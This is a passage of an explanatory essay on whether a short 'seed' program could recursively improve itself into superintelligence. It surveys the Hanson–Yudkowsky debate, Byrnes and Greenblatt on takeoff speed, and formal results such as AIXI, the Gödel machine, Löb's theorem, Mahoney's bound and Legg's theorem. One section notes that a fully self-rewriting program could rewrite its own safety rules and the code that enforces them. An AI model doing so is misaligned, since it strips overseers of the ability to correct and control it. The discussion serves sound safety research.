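In an exchange on LessWrong, a questioner asked how long the source code of machine-learning systems is compared with the models they learn, and wished that people would put numbers on their views about the seed. If the seed fits in a 500-line program, it has few places for small improvements, so progress should come from a few large insights and a sudden jump is more likely, whereas if even the smallest seed takes gigabytes of source code, progress should come in many small pieces. Code that stays short while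 AI improves would therefore be evidence against Hanson's view.

One respondent thought the size of the learned model had no bearing on how much has to be built in, since a programmer can give a neural network a hundred layers instead of ten by changing one number. The respondent suggested counting the hours that programmers spend on knowledge and abilities for each field. If every field needs a lot of this work, companies will build separate AIs for separate fields and trade with one another, as Hanson expected, but if fields need very little, one good idea might work everywhere. The respondent thought methods had so far carried over well between fields, and gave the example of a technique called batch normalisation, which was the same for translating text as for analysing images. For the human cortex, the respondent made a "wild guess" that a programmer who already knew the core algorithm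 would need only a few more kilobytes, about a page or two of text, to specify how the regions connect and when each one stops learning.

Counting programmers' hours leaves out the examples that a program learns from. Millions of people wrote the text used to train a language model, and hardly any of them were programming an AI at the time. The questioner also admitted that content and architecture are not cleanly separate. A data structure designed for one kind of task could count as either.

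### Whether AI research comes first

Even if a simple seed exists, it may not be the first AI to transform AI research. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in 2022 that improving AI is one of the many things people do. If AIs were about as good as people in general, they should overtake people at AI research at about the same time as at other work. He guessed that machines would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before they did so at AI research, and called this a made-up 50% confidence interval. Within AI research, machines would take over some parts while people still added value in others. He expected progress to accelerate over years, which is fast by historical standards but far slower than foom.

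Christiano contrasted this with a view he attributed to Yudkowsky's side, in which an early AI improves the parts of itself that it can, then stalls until a single innovation raises its loop gain above 1. The AI then takes off in a world where people still do most of the research. Christiano replied that even very weak systems can have a loop gain above 1, and that the interesting question is how long each round takes.

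Christiano also questioned whether AI would have a special talent for programming. Yudkowsky had suggested that people are bad programmers for their general intelligence because they have no "codic cortex", a brain region for code like the one they have for vision. An AI with such a faculty might become superb at rewriting itself while it was still mediocre at everything else. But Christiano pointed out that the programs that had learned to write code by 2022 wrote it in much the same style as people and with the same tools.

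Christiano expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value in other fields. His median estimate was nearer $1 trillion. He also expected the most powerful systems to come from large laboratories that spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computation. On this forecast, the first AI to speed up AI research dramatically would be a large industrial product. A small seed might still exist, but whoever found it would probably have used large systems in the search.

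The other side of the exchange answered that science has thresholds. Human brains did not evolve separate modules for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, and once people could do one science, they developed the others within a few centuries. An AI that crossed the same threshold might gain all these abilities at nearly the same time. This is a reasonable objection to Christiano's smooth curves, but it gives no reason to think AI research would come before the other sciences.

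### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* argues in detail that a small seed exists and that today's AI companies are not building it. Byrnes thinks large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, however much their makers add to them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that works like the human brain.

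His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out randomly wired, with about 100 million repeating units that all have a similar layered structure. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah where their ancestors evolved. The design also has to fit in the genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could learn everything the cortex can, and nobody has written one. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

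A natural objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but he points out that some simple ideas came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the theory of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework.

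He thinks the new algorithm would learn differently from language models. Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly, but he expects their abilities to level off near what people already know. Children can go beyond the language around them. Those who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

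Byrnes uses this difference to explain why he expects so little work to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. A learner that does not imitate has to reach human understanding by itself, and he expects whatever gets it there to take it further with a little more training. Its makers could then give it more neurons, run it faster, or copy it and merge what the copies learned. If they got stuck, about 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them find the brain's tricks that their system still lacked. He challenges people who expect gradual progress to name the bottleneck that would keep such a system impressive but not superhuman for years, and says he cannot think of one.

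Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card corresponds to about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading language model of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²², or roughly a fifteenth of the 3 × 10²³ that a commenter estimated for a human lifetime. He expects researchers to use more than one card, and he thinks that with ten or so data-centre chips they could take an AI from random wiring to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks.

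Bostrom's book gives a rough formula for the rate at which intelligence improves: *optimisation power* (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by *recalcitrance* (the difficulty of improving it). People who expect language models to lead to a sudden takeoff usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so progress would be sudden even if no AI helped with the research.

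Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a simple idea can still take years to make work. A 30-page guide could convey much of the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He expects the first version of any new method to be weak and wasteful, and to run on enormous computers. He argued that somebody with a much larger cluster would have automated big parts of AI research well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thought researchers would probably combine the new method with language models or with imitation, which would make the transition more gradual.

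Greenblatt also argued that the time needed to make an algorithm efficient is a bottleneck. He estimated that in Go, each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computation raised its skill by about 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, going from the level of a skilled player to far above the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the top humans, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, provided no larger group had got there first and nobody was deliberately holding back.

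Another commenter questioned whether the brain's algorithm is a single discovery. They argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain might contain about 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found a few of them would have a weak or very expensive general AI, and would still have to work hard to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a system with some pieces missing would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was almost complete. A third commenter supported him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that all worked, but somebody who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

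Byrnes's answer is consistent, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because a method that is missing one piece looks about as unimpressive as one that will never work.

Some readers thought the simple core had already been found. Several kinds of neural network now perform about as well as the *transformer*, the standard design for language models, but not much better. One reader inferred from this that the exact design matters little and that most gains come from scale. On this view, the simple core is a neural network, a rule for adjusting it, and a great deal of data and computation, and people overlook it because they expected something more elegant. An opponent replied that all these designs might share a limit because they share a general approach. Another commenter, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, suspected that the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that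 the missing pieces are elsewhere. In that case, the next AI might be a language model with some additions.

Writers also disagree about how much computation is needed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell disputed the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours. He argued that brains are already reasonably efficient and that intelligence needs computation in predictable amounts. One commenter expected better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain over 6 to 12 months before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary. According to a separate comment, Cannell's argument proves too much, since similar reasoning would seem to show that humans could never have left other animals so far behind.

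### Scoring the debate

In 2023, a reviewer on LessWrong went through about 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, looking for predictions that later events had tested. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky the point on Cyc, which language models have far surpassed without needing any of its facts. The reviewer also gave him a smaller point for expecting AI to arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains, since Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely to come first.

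Hanson did better on sharing and hardware. Nearly everyone now builds neural networks, mostly transformers, and improvements published by one laboratory help the others. Modern AI advanced largely because researchers ran old methods on much faster chips. Anyone who believed in 2008 that a desktop computer would be enough would have found the next 15 years very surprising. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, or level with Yudkowsky for readers who give Cyc a lot of weight.

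Other readers judged the same events differently. One thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse little of the old one. Engineers can combine two networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. On hardware, a commenter thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending today's chips. Another pointed out that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc fits badly with one general method having learned most of the skills by itself, given enough computation. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, as evidence for his side, while Hanson considers it very weak evidence because the program does only one thing.

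The dispute is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on what one counts. The code for the learning method is short, but the computation, the training data and the learned models are enormous. A commenter who counted all the software in the data centres that run language models put it at more than a gigabyte. In Google's paper on its language model PaLM 2, 18 people receive credit for the data, more than for the architecture. Yudkowsky was right that nobody would have to enter the world's knowledge by hand, but the system still needed that knowledge, as Hanson had argued.

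Measurements of progress don't separate the two contributions either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes cites three estimates, which imply that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months. Researchers usually call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name "probably a bit of a misnomer" because the figure includes gains from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and attributes a large fraction of the gains to data, though the claim rests on the author's experience rather than on detailed measurements.

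The most direct evidence on whether a few large insights matter more than many small ones comes from MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested individual innovations by experiment. Most of them brought small savings in compute that did not grow with the size of the training run. Together, these innovations saved less than tenfold and made up under 10% of the total improvement in the paper's extrapolation to 2025. Most of the gains over the past decade came from innovations that save more as the training run gets larger. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that a few ideas matter much more than the rest, but it also supports Hanson, because those ideas would have been worth far less on a 2008 desktop.

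Byrnes considers the long series of improvements to language models a poor guide to his forecast for brain-like AI. To the extent that the series is real, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and computation, which he does not expect brain-like AI to share. He may be right, but then the success of language models cannot count as evidence for his small seed either, because they started from short programs but became capable by learning from a large share of everything people have written.

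## What mathematical proofs allow and forbid

The short learning algorithm that Byrnes hopes for would be easy to write down if computing power were unlimited. Mathematicians defined several near-ideal learners and problem solvers decades ago, each in only a few lines. Some cannot be run exactly on any computer, and the rest would take impractically long on most problems that anyone cares about.

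### Ideal learners with short definitions

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, predicts how a string of bits will continue. It considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives a program of *k* bits a weight of 1/2ᵏ. The probability of each possible next bit is proportional to the total weight of the programs that output it. After 01010101, a short program that prints "01" forever outweighs a longer one that prints "01" four times and then something else.

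If the bits come from a process that a computer could simulate, even a random one, the squared differences between the method's predicted probabilities and the true ones are guaranteed to add up, on average, to a finite total, even over an endless string. That total is at most about a third of the number of bits in the shortest description of the process, so the method learns simple processes faster than complicated ones.

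Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can identify all of them. This is the *halting problem*, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. It makes Solomonoff's predictor *uncomputable*. A computer can get closer to the right probabilities by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell in general how close it has come.

*AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. It treats every program that fits its observations so far as a possible description of its environment, with the same weights as before. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter defined a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for *t* steps. It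 needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps for every decision. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, 2ˡ has more than 300 digits.

*Levin search*, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, suits problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of *k* bits a 1/2ᵏ share of the time. If some *k*-bit program can find and check a solution in *t* steps, Levin search needs at most about 2ᵏ × *t*. The factor 2ᵏ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal "up to a constant". But the constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one. Hutter later reduced the factor to about five for problems with a provably correct solution method, but his method has to search through proofs, which adds a fixed delay that is just as impractical.

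These results support the conjecture's first premise, that a short program suffices, but only if computation is unlimited. They also don't involve self-improvement. AIXI learns only from its environment and rewards, and its rule for choosing actions never changes. Levin search never improves its search method either. With unlimited computation, neither would need to improve itself. A real seed would have to get comparable results with a feasible amount of computation, and improving its own methods might be one way to do that.

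The lengths also depend on the programming language. A chess program that plays like a grandmaster could be very short in a language with a built-in command for doing so. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount doesn't matter for very long descriptions, but it can matter a great deal for a one-page seed, so an unusual language would have to count as part of the seed.

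Yampolskiy suggests that every system trying to improve itself to superintelligence would end up with much the same design, a computable relative of AIXI. He calls this the "RSI Convergence Theorem" but describes it as an intuition and gives no proof. The claim also assumes that there is a maximum level of intelligence and a single shortest program that reaches it.

### The Gödel machine

Levin search spends nearly all its time on useless programs and never learns to waste less. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that could replace any part of its own software, including the search, as long as it first proved that the change was worthwhile. He named it the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. *Gödel Machines* sets out the design, which works as follows:

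1. The designer supplies a problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The problem solver does the machine's ordinary work and may be quite poor. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also define *utility*, which is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The machine divides its time between the ordinary work and the search for proofs. The searcher tries out programs that generate proofs and, as in Levin search, gives the shorter ones more time.
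3. Along with a proof, such a program can produce a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular statement, the *target theorem*: running this rewrite at a certain moment will bring more utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
4. If the searcher finds a valid proof before that moment arrives, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may change the solver, the axioms and the proof searcher itself. Only the clock and the incoming data are out of its reach, because the hardware controls them.

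The axioms can describe, without circularity, a program that contains them, much as von Neumann's machine could carry its own description.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite a Gödel machine carries out is *globally optimal*, provided that the axioms are consistent and the utility can be expressed formally. An ordinary improver that accepts any improvement may get stuck, because a small gain now can block a larger one later. The Gödel machine avoids this because its target theorem compares rewriting now with continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes every better rewrite the search might still find. A proof that rewriting now has higher utility therefore also proves that waiting is not worth it. As Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), this holds even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

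The same proof must also account for effects on later self-improvement, because a rewrite that makes the machine worse at finding future improvements lowers its lifetime utility. The designer therefore doesn't need to add a second program to improve the improver and a third to improve the second. On paper, the Gödel machine is a clear case of strong self-improvement, and because its design is logically consistent, it shows that logic does not rule out strong self-improvement in general.

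The Gödel machine's optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that happen, and it doesn't guarantee that any will. The machine might run its original software forever while its searcher works through useless proofs. The theorem's guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Consistent axioms can still be false about the world, and a machine with a wrong description of its environment could prove that a harmful change is useful.

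Some improvements may also be impossible to prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. *Gödel Machines* accepts this limit and claims that the machine can remove hidden slowdowns only if the speed-up is provably useful. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either". That seems too strong, because an engineer can try a new algorithm on a thousand problems and keep it because it worked, without proving that it will work on the next one. A Gödel machine could do something similar only if its axioms let it derive a proof about expected utility from test results.

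The seed is also hard to keep small. A poor solver and a proof searcher might be fairly short, but exact axioms for a modern processor would be long, and a useful description of the outside world could be even longer. Zhang and colleagues call designs of this kind notoriously difficult to implement. Practical systems that share the name use tests instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor

A machine that acts only on proofs has difficulty designing a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose the successor takes any action it can prove safe. The original can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same axioms, the original would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

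*Löb's theorem*, from 1955, implies that a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, and would be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the resulting difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. A machine can still prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor has weaker axioms, but this is a poor basis for endless improvement because each generation can prove less than the one before.

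The obstacle rules out a blanket guarantee but still allows some individual rewrites. If a machine can prove that a new sorting routine gives exactly the same answers as the old one in half the time, it can install the routine without trusting anyone's reasoning. Researchers have also found partial ways around the problem for systems that reason with probabilities. Like people, a system that is satisfied with strong evidence doesn't need a proof that it is sound, but the optimality theorem no longer applies to it.

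Yampolskiy describes another difficulty, the *procrastination paradox*. If making a change tomorrow is just as good as making it today, a machine may put it off every day and never make it. In this simple version, a small penalty for delay would make acting today the better choice, and most real tasks have one.

### Mahoney's bound

The best-known mathematical argument against self-improvement comes from Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out random changes followed by selection from outside, as well as any external information on how to improve. A few months later he had a draft paper and a program he called "rather trivial".

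In Mahoney's model, each program writes the next, and each does better than the last at some fixed goal. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Call the seed *P*₁. It involves no randomness and receives nothing from outside, so it completely determines the program it writes, *P*₂. That program determines *P*₃, and so on.
2. Anyone who wants to reproduce the *n*th program, *P*ₙ, therefore needs only the seed, the number *n* and a short instruction to keep running each new program until the *n*th appears.
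3. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then *K*(*P*ₙ) is at most about *K*(*P*₁) + log₂ *n* + *c*, where the constant *c* covers the instruction.

After a million rounds, the program's shortest description can have grown by only about 20 bits, less than three characters of text, and after a billion rounds by about 30 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system would gain very little knowledge in practice, even if recursive self-improvement is possible in theory.

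The derivation is sound, but it applies only to a closed system. If the programs receive *F* bits of feedback from outside, a complete description has to include that feedback, so the limit rises by *F*. A million pass-or-fail results from real experiments could add as much as a million bits. Random numbers also raise the limit, though a program that stores a million coin flips hasn't learned anything useful. If the evaluator is part of the seed, as the rules of a board game might be, its results follow from the seed and add nothing by this measure.

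Mahoney intended the restriction. In *A model of RSI*, an exchange from September 2008, he wrote that machine learning, human education, evolution and the growth of culture were not recursive self-improvement in his sense, because they use information that was not there at the start or because the agents and the larger system have different goals. He did count computer programs that help to design faster computers, and books on how to write books. His correspondent, Denis, objected that a program that rewrites itself is not really different from one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that his definition did not separate self-improvement from any simple program whose output improves the longer it runs. For example, a program that only counts upward would qualify if the goal were a large number.

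The bound on Kolmogorov complexity matters little for a seed with access to the world, because nearly everything known to have become intelligent did so by learning from its surroundings. It could still matter for a program that studies only its own code, if Kolmogorov complexity were a good measure of capability.

### What Kolmogorov complexity leaves out

Yudkowsky argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that complexity is a very bad measure of capability. He imagined that the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down. A program that simulated the whole universe from those laws would then have a complexity of about 500 bits, however many civilisations arose in it. A single planet would have a much higher complexity than the universe around it, because a program that printed only that planet would have to specify where to find it. Similarly, if a closed program simulated the evolution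 of 10⁴⁴ organisms and printed the winner, the winner would be no more complex than the rules of the contest, but it could still be far more capable than the first organism.

A more technical version of the objection holds that a mind has to absorb complexity from outside to become better at mathematics. This version is based on the halting problem. A program can solve the halting problem for all programs up to some length, but that length can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is a ceiling on what a program of a given complexity can do, and that nearly all programs are far below it. Adding complexity also does not by itself add ability, since "a bucket of random bits" would make a program more complex without making it better at mathematics.

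He also doubted that observation helps much with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every experience it might have, along with its own reactions, and so learn whatever mathematics those experiences would have taught it. Observation is much more useful for finding out which of many possible worlds the system lives in. He accepted that a closed system could not advance its mathematics beyond that of an unimaginably vast civilisation, and so could not solve certain very hard problems about programs with only 100 states.

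Yudkowsky's examples show that a small increase in description length is compatible with an enormous increase in ability, but they need too much computation to show what a real program would achieve. The LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives a more practical example. The source code of AlphaZero after one game against itself is the same as after 10²⁰ games, apart from about four characters that give the number of games. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so the two versions count as nearly identical, even though the one with more training would be a much stronger Go opponent.

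The discussion was a reply to a Twitter user, Anton, who made a later form of Mahoney's argument. He claimed that a program can't write a more intelligent successor because a more intelligent program must be more complex. One reply compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them, while the second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity. The second can be shorter and still predict better. A bad reasoner may also be very complex, since a full description of it has to include all its peculiar mistakes.

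Some commenters read Anton as assuming that the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, in which case a better predictor would have to be longer. But a human-written seed and its first few successors are very unlikely to be the shortest programs at their level. They could all improve for a long time by removing mistakes.

Anton's argument is right on one point. If someone flips a coin and hides it, an AI can't find out how it landed by building a more intelligent successor. The same holds for any fact about the world that can't be deduced from what the AI already knows. But an AI can still gain a great deal from information it already has or could easily get, since it hasn't worked out every consequence of its knowledge or read everything on the internet. It could make progress on both by running faster or running a million copies of itself.

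Yampolskiy sketches an even shorter proof that self-improvement is impossible, but it relies on an ambiguity in "can solve." Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. With unlimited time, the original could solve the problem by first becoming its successor, but it may not be able to do so within an hour, even if the successor can.

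A closed system can also get worse, and Mahoney's bound does not rule this out. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a model trained repeatedly to match the distribution of its own outputs, and concludes that training ends in a degenerate state. One reason is that a finite sample misses some rare cases, which then disappear from the next generation and cannot return. The conclusion applies to a loop that only imitates itself. As the paper acknowledges, a loop with an external anchor behaves differently, and so may one that checks its outputs against a definite rule, such as whether a proof is valid.

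### Legg's theorem and the demands of the real world

A stronger argument against a very short seed comes from a theorem in Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be as simple and general as Solomonoff's. He defined learning a sequence as eventually making no more mistakes on it, and proved that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more.

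The proof constructs, for any computable predictor, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. If the predictor outputs 1, the next bit is 0. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each answer. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence built against it must have complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity must be close to *n* or higher.

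Solomonoff's predictor avoids the theorem only because it is uncomputable. Legg also showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, powerful predictors exist, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that any particular program is one. Someone might therefore have an extremely general learner without being able to prove how general it is.

In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cites Legg's theorem when he considers how small a self-improving system could be. He suggests the lower limit might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus that of some model of the environment. The complexity of the hardware or language is modest, but he has no figure for that of the environment model.

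A one-page seed program is far too small to learn every possible sequence. A page of 3,000 characters holds at most 24,000 bits, and no program of that length could learn every sequence much more complex than that. But a short program can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats a random million-bit pattern forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a program of a few lines can learn it by looking for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the data so far. Once the program has seen enough repetitions, it makes no more mistakes. It only needs to assume that the sequence repeats, because almost all the complexity comes from the data.

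Whether a predictor needs Legg's full generality in the real world depends on which sequences occur there. His proof defeats a short predictor with sequences constructed by running that predictor first, which takes longer than the prediction itself. Storms and chemical reactions don't produce sequences this way, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor and a faster computer could, whether in a war or a financial market. A small seed could probably learn most of science without learning every possible sequence, but anyone who knew exactly how it worked could still exploit it.

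The *No Free Lunch theorems*, which Yampolskiy also cites, are a similarly weak obstacle. Under these theorems, every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, but that average gives equal weight to worlds with no pattern. In a world with regular laws, a method that tries simple explanations first has an advantage.

Some limits apply to any machine, however it came about. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which computers have solved, so no later program can play it better. He notes that if some hard classes of problem have no fast exact solution, as most computer scientists believe, even a superintelligence will have to approximate. He adds that any further gains on these problems will come from hardware, but better approximation methods could also help. These limits cap performance on particular tasks and leave machines plenty of room to exceed human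 ability on others.

### Wang's model of an efficient search

Even if self-improvement is possible, it might be no faster than trying programs at random. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, a long enough series leads to superintelligence. His argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, tried to replace such assumptions with an analysable model.

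Wang starts with a finite set of programs that write other programs. Each has a fixed probability of producing each of the others, regardless of what happened earlier. The system runs its current program and switches to the program it produces only if that program scores better. The process ends when it reaches one particular program in the set, the target.

A program's score is the expected number of steps the system will take to get from it to the target. That number depends on which switches the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang proved that a consistent set of scores still always exists and gave a way to compute it, starting at the target and working outwards.

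His example has four programs, and program 1 is the target. Program 2 produces program 1 three-quarters of the time, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 produces each of the four programs equally often. Waiting for program 1 would take four steps on average, but accepting program 2 as well reduces the average to 8/3. Program 4 never produces the target directly, but it often produces program 2 and needs about 3.06 steps on average. A program can therefore be useful because of what it produces, even if it isn't the target.

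Wang then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The first program chose evenly among all of them, and every other program could produce only 10 to 100 others. The expected number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the system always reached the target. Picking programs at random would have taken about a million tries on average.

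The search is fast because the score shows how far each program is from the target. Wang acknowledges that computing the score took longer than trying every program in the set. The calculation also starts from the target, so anyone who could do it would not need the search. He found the logarithmic time in simulations on random sets and did not prove it. His existence proof shows that self-improvement can be defined precisely and isn't contradictory. He left open whether a real system could have an evaluator that takes little compute and works nearly as well, which a small seed would need.

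### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that there is an *introspection threshold*, a modern counterpart to von Neumann's critical size. A system below it stalls or gets worse when it tries to improve itself, while a system above it can keep improving without human help. By introspection they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operations well enough to find and fix faults, which doesn't require consciousness.

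Their starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Take any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes. Kleene proved that some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). In practice, this means that a programmer can always write a program as if its complete source code were available to it as data. The simplest example is a *quine*, a program that prints its own code. This one is in the programming language Python and has 31 characters:

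`c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)`

The quoted text is a template for the whole program, and the last instruction fills in that template with the template's own text. Von Neumann's automaton has the same two parts, a description and a machine that uses it.

Zhang and colleagues replace printing with three operations. The program simulates itself for up to *T* steps, evaluates what happened, and outputs a modified version of its own code, which runs next. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The limit is necessary because a simulation without one might never finish.

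A program can keep a compact description of itself and expand it when needed, or test a modified copy on a small problem, so it doesn't have to hold a running copy of every part of itself at once. This answers one of the objections Yampolskiy collects, that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left for the result. But a program can't, in general, predict its own behaviour without doing about as much work as the behaviour itself takes.

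The paper proves several things about these programs, though some of the theorems are weaker than they sound:

- *Completeness.* Starting from such a program, some finite series of self-modifications leads to any source code whatever, and can rewrite any part of the program along the way, including the part that makes the changes. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible strings in order. It is a proof that the destination is reachable, by a route no better than blind search.
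- *Necessity.* A finite system that can deliberately make any change to any part of itself must contain a description of itself and something that interprets it. This assumes that the system receives none of its own code from outside and works out every change itself. A program that reads its source code from a disk escapes the theorem, and so does a population that changes by random mutation. The paper regards such systems as not fully autonomous, but they might still improve.
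- *Equivalence with the Gödel machine.* If the evaluator accepts only valid proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem and the modifier searches for such proofs, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine and inherits its optimality.

None of these theorems establishes the threshold, which the paper labels a conjecture. Whether performance rises depends on the evaluator and the modifier, and the formal model doesn't guarantee it. The hard part is knowing which change to make. If there is a threshold, it needn't require a large seed, since a quine can hold a complete description of itself in 31 characters, and making that description useful mainly requires the simulator and the evaluator.

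The paper reports mixed evidence of what it calls "quasi-introspection" in today's language models. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could, but in another comparison, 21 models showed no such advantage when they judged language. A model's weights are also far larger than the text it can read at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, which is ordinary code, but that leaves the model inside it unchanged.

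The completeness theorem implies that a program able to rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite any safety rule in its code, along with the code that enforces the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a barrier outside the program's reach, such as separate hardware or human oversight, can protect the rule unconditionally. Their proof shows that a path to breaking the rule exists. A program with a strict evaluator might never take that path, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

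Their last main result is that no program can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, the result that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. For example, a program that performs well can be modified to run a long calculation first, so that it starts its real work only if the calculation finishes. Deciding whether the modified program performs well then requires deciding whether the calculation ever finishes, which is the halting problem again.

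The result rules out an evaluator that is right about every program, but not one that is right about the programs a self-improving system is likely to write, which are usually small variations on something that already works. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about programs designed for a specific purpose. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what a program does within *T* steps. This test always produces an answer, but it can reject a program that would have succeeded on step *T* + 1 or accept one that is about to fail.

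## What biological evolution and the brain show

Organisms vary, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes. This process, natural selection, works without any proof that a change is an improvement. As far as anyone knows, it is the only simple adaptive process that has produced general intelligence. It is therefore the best evidence that a small seed can be enough, although it took about four billion years and operated across a whole planet.

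### What natural selection started with

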